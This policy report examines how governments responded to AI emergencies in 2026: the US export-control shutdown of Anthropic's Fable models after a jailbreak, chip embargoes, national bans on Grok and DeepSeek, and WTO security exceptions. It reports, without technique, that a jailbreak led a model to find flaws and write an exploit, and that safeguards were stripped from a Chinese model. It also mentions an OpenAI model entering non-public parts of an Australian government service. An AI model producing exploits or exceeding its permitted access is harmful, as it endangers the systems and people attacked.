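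Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government rang at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

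The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When Dario Amodei called Lutnick to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, so the order newly excluded mostly people in allied countries and foreigners living in America.

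Officials gave more than one reason. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials told Anthropic in conversation that the problem was the jailbreak. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) mentions a further concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or pull the model.

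Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and already known. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

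Later tests strengthened Anthropic's case. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, and the tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials may have had intelligence that they did not share. But a ban based on nationality is a strange response to a jailbreak, which would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one.

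### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost daily. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

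On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that Lutnick set: Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

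Perez sees the staged return as the kind of structured reopening that AI laws almost entirely neglect. The restart depended on a repair and on tests by someone other than the developer. But the government and the company worked out these conditions while the models were offline, so another developer could not have known in advance what it would have to prove.

The order also changed how other companies behaved. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, without being ordered to, and released them widely in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. If the administration agreed with a non-binding international recommendation, it could use this kind of threat to get companies in the United States to follow it.

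### Does using a model from abroad count as an export?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. An ordinary user, however, sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back without ever receiving the weights.

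Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the government's position stretches the export rules considerably. The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Lutnick's letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. He also cited a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters quoted an export-control expert who said the department had never used that power before.

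The government could reply that access may give away more than it seems to, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein adds that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. This second argument would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

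In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An emergency order can therefore achieve its purpose before a court has time to review it.

### What happened to allies

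Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump put the chance at zero, and that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable into their work. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the ban still covered its foreign staff. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered access in early June and the order blocked it days later.

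G7 leaders met at Évian, France, that same week and discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban, according to three diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation without diversifying. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes an angrier Dutch member of the European Parliament, who said Europe needed its own models, including open-weight ones, or would face "digital colonization".

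Despite these reactions, the allies still wanted American technology. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, during the weeks of the ban. On 1 July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Lifting the controls didn't settle who would get the next model. By August the White House had completed its framework for early access but planned to keep it private, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.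 A country without early access to a model can't check for itself whether an emergency finding about it is correct.

### Chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. The rules also apply to many chips from foreign factories that use American technology, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan.

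The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to many countries and put some model weights under export control. In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in May it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. In August it agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 it agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell China the more powerful H200.

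Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could often rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring overseas data centres to get a licence if they provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Providers still have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the access, and shipments already on their way can finish by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

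The new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, the step that lawyers had found missing in June. The rule concerns chips, so it doesn't settle whether a foreigner who asks an American model a question is receiving an export.

### How quickly does a chip embargo bite?

An embargo stops new deliveries, but the chips a country already has keep running. The country falls behind only as those chips wear out and as other countries install more and better ones.

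Suppose 5 percent of a country's AI chips fail each year. One month into an embargo, the country still has about 99.6 percent of its chips, and after two years it has about 90 percent. A rival that started with the same number and doubled its stock every year would by then have more than four times as many. An embargo can therefore put a country far behind in a long competition, but it would achieve almost nothing in an emergency that lasts a week.

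Real embargoes work more slowly than this, because buyers stock up when they expect one and smugglers replace some of the lost supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s. Chinese manufacturers also make their own AI chips, and an embargo guarantees them customers.

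Ending remote access is much faster, since a cloud company can close an account in minutes. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, even though the deadline is still months away. An embargo would work just as quickly if chipmakers could switch off their chips remotely, but few governments would want to buy such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 could be switched off this way, which Nvidia denied.

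None of this would do much in the stolen-weights case. The thieves are renting servers that already have their chips, and an embargo on the rival would leave those servers running. The thieves could also rent under a false name, so a ban on supplying them works only after someone has identified the account. Chips are more useful as leverage over the country with the large data centre and no AI agency, because it will need new chips from American suppliers within a few years. Washington could warn that future deliveries depend on switching off the servers now. This could work within days, but only if the country believed that complying would end the threat.

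### How the other side can retaliate

China has answered American technology controls with controls on materials the rest of the world needs. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory chips. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

A larger dispute followed in 2025. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Car makers ran short within weeks, and in May Ford shut a plant in Chicago for a week. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced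 chips and for AI research with possible military uses. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, the two countries suspended the September and October measures for a year.

The effects were still visible at the September 2026 summit, where the two leaders extended their trade truce by two months while American officials were still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to appropriate levels, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Each government now has some leverage over the other. As of July, Commerce had not added any names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. The gap began in the month of the truce, and a wish to preserve the truce likely explains it. The November chip rule tested that restraint, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to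 China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

The dispute over Nexperia shows how retaliation can hurt countries that had little part in the original quarrel. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that cars use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took power to block the company's major decisions, saying it feared that important technology would leave Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. About 70 percent of the company's European-made chips went to China for packaging, so the ban cut off customers around the world. By the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, but the conflict between the company's Dutch and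 Chinese operations continued.

Retaliation in an AI emergency might harm cooperation most. In the stolen-weights case, Washington needs the rival to find and turn off certain servers. If it announced an embargo the same week, the rival would have a reason to refuse, or to keep a copy of the model as compensation. The US–China incident channel would also be vulnerable, because either government could stop answering it without hurting its own industry.

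### When withholding would be a sound response

A supplier has a good case for withholding when it can identify a dangerous recipient and that recipient cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. A cloud company that keeps renting servers to the thieves after a warning should lose its supply of chips and spare parts. No government should approve selling exceptional hacking tools to a buyer who is attacking hospitals. The UN Security Council and most allies would probably support such narrow measures.

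A supplier may also have to act before it can identify anyone. If someone found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocked most of a model's hacking abilities, a few days' suspension would be reasonable while engineers looked for a fix. The suspension should apply to Americans as well as foreigners, since the flaw would be in the product. The June order had that effect, as Lutnick intended. But nobody had shown that the jailbreak was universal, and Anthropic's tests indicate that anyone could have downloaded a Chinese model and found the same flaws.

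No international body had recommended anything in June 2026, so the suspension was unilateral but did not exceed any recommendation. If a declaration had asked governments to get the jailbreak fixed and watch for attacks, a ban on access for all foreigners would have gone well beyond it. So would an embargo on chip exports to a whole country because criminals had rented one of its data centres. Trade law might restrain such an embargo, though it has a broad exception for security.

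Withholding access can also defeat its own purpose by strengthening competitors. After the June order, companies hurried to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, the security expert Alex Stamos told *The Verge*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Sacks, who had defended the June order, warned that bogging down American companies was how to lose the race.

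### Countries without defensive tools

The strongest argument against a broad cut-off is that, in an emergency involving automated hacking, a ban on foreign access would deprive most of the victims of the best tool for finding and repairing flaws, while the attackers would keep their own tools.

Poor countries would suffer most from a cutoff. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* reports the IMF's warning that emerging and developing economies may be especially exposed, because attackers look for regions with weaker defences. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's head, said rich countries would have to help the developing world defend itself, since the financial system is too interconnected to tolerate weak links (The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*). Rich countries can lack access too. The same report describes euro-area finance ministers demanding access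 to Mythos after learning that no EU institution could see what it found.

American defenders can protect foreigners to some extent. When they use a model to fix flaws in a popular browser or operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. But they are unlikely to examine software used only by one country's hospitals or payment system. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so countries that install updates slowly may be in more danger for a while.

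Wider access increases the risk that someone will leak an account or misuse the model. A supplier could reduce that risk by running the model on other countries' code itself. A foreign cybersecurity agency would send in its software, and the supplier would examine it on its own servers and return a list of flaws and repairs. But the agency would then have to trust an American company with a list of its own country's weaknesses. Many governments would find that hard, given reports, described by Chatham House, that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Allies might accept the arrangement, but a rival would almost certainly refuse it.

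Commerce made exceptions to the Mythos ban two weeks after it began, when its letter of 26 June restored access for more than 100 named institutions, all of them American. Before the next emergency, officials could agree on a similar list of foreign hospitals, banks and cybersecurity agencies, which would then keep their access without interruption if an order cut off everyone else.

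## Might governments ban foreign AI services?

Governments have already banned foreign AI services several times without an international body first declaring an emergency. Most acted over privacy, security or pornography. A government usually can't make a foreign developer fix a model it is worried about, but it can tell its own officials to stop using the model and block it on its networks.

Governments can ban a foreign AI service from official devices much more easily than they can ban the public from using it. Like any employer, a government can decide what its own staff install. A public ban restricts what private people can choose, so the government normally needs to identify a law that the company appears to have broken.

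| Ban | Start | Legal basis | Who lost access | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law | The public | Access returned on 28 April 2023 |
| DeepSeek in Italy | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | The public | No end date set |
| DeepSeek in Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Cybersecurity rules for public bodies | Government agencies, then also public schools and state-owned companies | No end date set |
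| DeepSeek in Australia | 4 February 2025 | The government's internal security policy | Federal agencies | No end date set |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Privacy law, through a recommendation that the company accepted | People who hadn't yet downloaded the app | Downloads returned on 28 April 2025 |
| Grok in Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | Ministry rules on illegal online content | The public | Conditional return on 1 February 2026 |
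| Grok in Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | The public | Access returned on 23 January 2026 |
| DeepSeek in the US government | 24 July 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act 2018 | Federal civilian agencies | No end date set |

The public bans that ended lasted between 12 days and about ten weeks, and each ended after the company made or promised changes. In Italy's first case, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, ten days after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. On 11 April 2023 the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

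DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, told the same Italian authority that European law did not apply to it, which left the authority with nothing to negotiate. In South Korea, the company accepted the privacy regulator's advice to suspend new downloads while it fixed its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it.

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on government computers earlier that February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). On 11 February, Virginia became the third American state to do the same, and its order also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network (Inside Global Tech, 2025). Bans on official use tend to last because governments can keep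 them in place without negotiating with the company.

### Grok, one country at a time

Around the new year of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, on 3 and 8 January. According to Bernama, the national news agency, the replies relied mostly on users to report abuse, which the regulator decided did not address risks in the tool's design. On 9 January X put some limits on image generation, as Ang (2026) notes in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*.

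Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan (2026), *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). An Indonesian official objected on grounds of privacy and image rights, saying Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornography made from photographs of the country's residents (Michigan Public (2026)). Malaysia relied on its law against obscene content online. The Philippines also blocked Grok but had restored access by 26 January (ContentAsia (2026), *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*).

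Other governments took different measures. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided X's offices in Paris, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop producing sexualised content. India demanded compliance reports, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that xAI responded by stopping the images only where they were illegal. The company also told the Philippines it would adapt Grok to the local market by removing all pornographic content, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

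The article in Just Security is a little too pessimistic in concluding that nobody effectively stopped Grok, and that nobody could have without coordination between countries. Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed that it had added safeguards, and Indonesia got a written commitment within about three weeks, along with the option of suspending Grok again. But each block protected only against misuse by people within the country, so a woman in Kuala Lumpur gained little from either country's action if someone elsewhere could still upload her photograph.

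Just Security proposes a standing network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, with binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign notification agreements that set a minimum response every signatory could manage. A declaration could add a common list of changes for the company to make and a common test of whether it had made them. X would then have faced one set of demands and found it harder to satisfy Malaysia while leaving the images available elsewhere.

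### After the incidents of summer 2026

No government appears to have banned a foreign AI service because of the security incidents of July to September 2026. Australia had an obvious reason to consider a ban, since an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of one of its government services, but it doesn't seem to have restricted OpenAI's products. Dependence on American models may explain some of this restraint, since American allies had spent June asking for more access to them.

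The nearest thing to a new ban was the US order against DeepSeek, dated 24 July. It had little to do with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security worried that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese intelligence agencies could access the data, and that the models might contain malware. The order became public only in October. It covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, but agencies can ask for exceptions. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

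Some members of Congress want to go further. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is promoting a bill that would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal computer systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

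On 20 November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)). They found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Airbnb runs an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. These figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

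The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. The chairmen also want an American programme of open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials", as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A bill of materials would list the models inside a product. None of the recommendations is binding, and most private use would remain legal even if Congress adopted them all.

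Their strongest argument concerns dependence. DoorDash said replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company in that position couldn't obey an emergency ban. The bill of materials would be useful whichever country the model came from, because an operator can't remove a model without knowing it is there.

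The chairmen's argument about hacking is much less persuasive, because barring government contractors from using a model does not stop criminals from downloading it. The chairmen warn that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that researchers removed most of its safeguards for about $4,400. They also cite breaches at several large South Korean banks and financial institutions in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). Both are good reasons to strengthen defences.

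### How would a ban work, and who could get round it?

Removing an app from the app stores is quick, because Apple and Google run the stores on most phones and can remove an app in a single country. During the Grok affair, US senators asked both companies to drop X. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Removal stops many new users, but people who already have the app keep it, and anyone can open the website in a browser.

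Governments can also order internet providers to block the service. The simplest method is to make them refuse to look up the numerical address behind the service's name. Indonesia and Malaysia did this, but eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users got round it almost at once by changing a network setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Blocking the numerical address is harder to evade but can disrupt other services that share it. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it cut off millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated businesses lost service, and Telegram kept working.

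A ban works better when the company cooperates, because it can check a customer's location, telephone number and payment card. OpenAI cooperated in Italy in 2023, but many users still regained access. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor also rose. A ban that people can evade within days won't stop determined users, but it may still be worthwhile if it keeps most ordinary users away from a faulty product.

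Resellers make evasion even easier. Claude is officially blocked in China, but brokers there sell access through other people's accounts (IANS, *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, 2026). In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that such middlemen could leak or trade their data (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, 2026). A ban meant to protect users can therefore leave them with a less secure way to use the same service.

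Blocking payments affects business customers more than people using a free chatbot. Since 2006, the United States has required banks to have procedures for stopping payments to illegal gambling sites, and a government could write a similar rule for payments to a named AI company. A customer's foreign subsidiary could still pay the bill, and a reseller might accept cryptocurrency.

Procurement rules are narrower but much easier to enforce, because a government can inspect its own systems and refuse to pay suppliers who break the rules. The American removal orders generally apply to private systems only if they belong to a federal contractor or subcontractor covered by the order, according to the underlying regulation on govinfo, the government's publications site. To enforce procurement rules, officials still have to know what they are buying. Anysphere, an American company, built the main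 model in its coding tool on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Chinese model.

None of these methods affect weights that someone has already downloaded, and the user can retrain the model and rename it. A government could make possession illegal, but it would have to search computers to enforce the law. In practice, a government can keep an open-weight model out of public offices and respectable companies, and make it somewhat harder to find.

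### A limit in American law

The US President's emergency economic powers look like the fastest way to ban a foreign AI service, but an exemption for information may limit them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. Under it, the President can't use the Act to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress was mostly thinking of books, films and recordings from countries under sanctions.

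President Trump used the Act in August 2020 against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. On 27 September a federal judge in Washington stopped the ban on TikTok downloads hours before it was due to begin. He found that the videos and messages exchanged on TikTok were probably informational materials, so the ban would at least indirectly regulate them. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked other parts of the TikTok ban on similar grounds in October. A judge in California blocked the WeChat ban on constitutional grounds instead, finding that it raised serious questions about the right to free speech because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app.

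Courts haven't decided whether the exemption would protect a foreign chatbot. Its answers are information in the ordinary sense, but the government could reply that the Treasury's sanctions rules have long limited the exemption to works that already exist, while a chatbot writes its answer only after someone asks. The government could also cite the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which relied partly on powers from the same Act. But antivirus software mainly protects a computer, while a chatbot's purpose is to give people text and images.

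Congress can avoid the problem by passing a law. In April 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law also lets the President extend the requirement to other apps controlled by foreign adversaries, but it covers only services on which users see one another's content, so it might not cover a chatbot that answers each person privately.

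The exemption does not affect procurement, so officials could still remove a foreign model from government computers on the day of a declaration. It also constrains only the United States. Trade rules on services may limit what other governments can do, but enforcing them takes much longer than getting a ruling from an American judge.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Foreign governments grounded the 737 MAX before the US regulator did, and they turned out to be right. The two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. By the end of 12 March, Britain, Australia and Singapore had joined China and the EU in grounding the aircraft, while the US regulator still maintained that it had found no basis for doing so. Canada grounded it the next day, after satellite data suggested that the two flights had followed similar paths, and the United States did the same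 a few hours later.

The foreign regulators had little technical evidence of their own. They knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, both soon after take-off. The US regulator, which knew more, had estimated in December 2018 that the fault behind the first crash might cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A developer's home government may also have the best information about an AI model, but it has the most to lose by admitting that the model is dangerous.

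The early bans made sense because every aircraft had the same software, another crash would have been irreversible, and airlines could use other planes. They also worked, because they kept the aircraft out of each country's airspace. Some AI emergencies would be similar. If attackers had secretly altered a popular model so that it leaked hospital records, a country that blocked the model would protect its patients immediately.

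If thieves use model weights stolen from an American developer to carry out attacks, a country would do better to block traffic from the thieves' servers than to ban the developer's service, because a ban would not stop the attacks.

The return to service was less orderly than the grounding. European regulators cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, two months after American regulators did, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China had technical conditions of its own, but it was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders couldn't easily tell how much each contributed to the delay.

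### When is an early ban prudent?

A government has good reason to act early when the danger comes from using the service, the harm could be severe or permanent, and people have an acceptable alternative. It shouldn't have to wait for the developer's home regulator or for an international finding. It should limit the ban to the affected model or version, set an early expiry date, and publish the conditions the company must meet to have the ban lifted. Italy's 2023 order lacked those conditions at first, but the authority supplied them within two weeks.

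Acting on suspicion can also hurt the wrong people. In May 2011 officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for an E. coli outbreak that eventually killed more than 50 people. Tests soon cleared the cucumbers, but on 2 June Russia banned fresh vegetables from the whole EU. Investigators then traced the outbreak to sprouts from a German farm. Spanish growers estimated their losses at about €200 million a week. A first report about an AI incident could be just as wrong, especially when several developers' models are capable of the same attack. Limiting a ban to one product and a few days would reduce the damage from a mistake.

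Suppose a declaration recommended that governments suspend one version of a model until its developer had repaired it. A country would exceed that recommendation if it blocked all of the developer's products, or every model from the developer's home country. Blocking all of the developer's products might be defensible if the developer couldn't say which of them shared the fault. A ban on every model from the home country seems hard to defend, and would look more like trade policy than a safety measure, since rival developers there train their models separately.

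An excess measure can be justified. The first countries to ground the 737 MAX were right to go further than the aircraft's own regulator advised. They were responding to two crashes of the same model, so anyone could see why they had singled it out. A government that wants to go further than an AI declaration should be able to point to similarly clear evidence, such as a test that other countries' experts could repeat.

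## What could keep unilateral measures in check?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid many of the restrictions that governments might impose in an AI emergency, including most chip embargoes. But a security exception lets a state depart from these rules to protect its essential security interests. A badly worded AI emergency declaration could make that exception easier to use.

### Trade rules on chips and other goods

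The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, covers AI chips. Article XI prohibits bans, quotas and restrictive licensing on exports as well as imports, and Article I requires a government to treat all WTO members alike. An embargo on a single country would normally break both rules.

Article XI has sometimes worked. In 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's limits on rare earth exports. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource, but it lost its appeal in August 2014 and dropped the quotas within months.

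Governments can defend some restrictions under Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human life or health. A WTO panel, the group of experts that hears a dispute, considers whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the government is discriminating unfairly. France's ban on asbestos passed this test in 2001, after Canada challenged it.

The security exception, Article XXI, gives governments much more freedom. It covers action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security, provided the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States might not need an emergency to defend its chip controls, because it could argue that the chips supply foreign militaries. That argument fits its November 2026 rule, which restricts sales to data centres in countries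 under arms embargoes (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The exception also protects states carrying out their UN Charter obligations on peace and security, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) sets out. If the Security Council ordered governments to stop supplying the thieves' data centre, those that obeyed would be safe from a trade complaint. A recommendation creates no obligation, so it would not give them this protection.

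### How a WTO panel tests a claim of emergency

In 2016 Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking lorries and trains that carried Ukrainian goods across Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that each government judges for itself when the security exception applies, and the United States supported that view. The panel rejected it in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), and asked four questions instead:

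1. Did an emergency in international relations exist, as a matter of objective fact?
2. Did the government introduce the measure during that emergency?
3. Has the government stated its essential security interests in good faith and clearly enough?
4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the government alone decides whether the measure was necessary. It doesn't have to show that a milder one would have failed.

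The panel took an emergency to mean armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they also raise military or public-order concerns. Russia easily met this definition because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Russia had said very little about its security interests, but the panel accepted its explanation because the emergency was so close to war. A government facing a less obvious emergency would have to explain its security interests in more detail.

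*Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) criticises the plausibility test as circular and too lenient, because the government names the interest and the panel then asks only whether the measure could conceivably serve it. But a government can still fail the test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, yet found no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied Qatari sports channels.

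The United States failed on the first question in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that a worldwide glut threatened its security. Its evidence included statements of concern from the G7 and from the chair of an OECD ministerial meeting. The panel that heard China's complaint was not persuaded that the glut amounted to an emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022). That month, another panel was also not persuaded that there was such an emergency in a dispute over American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong (*United States–Origin Marking Requirement*).

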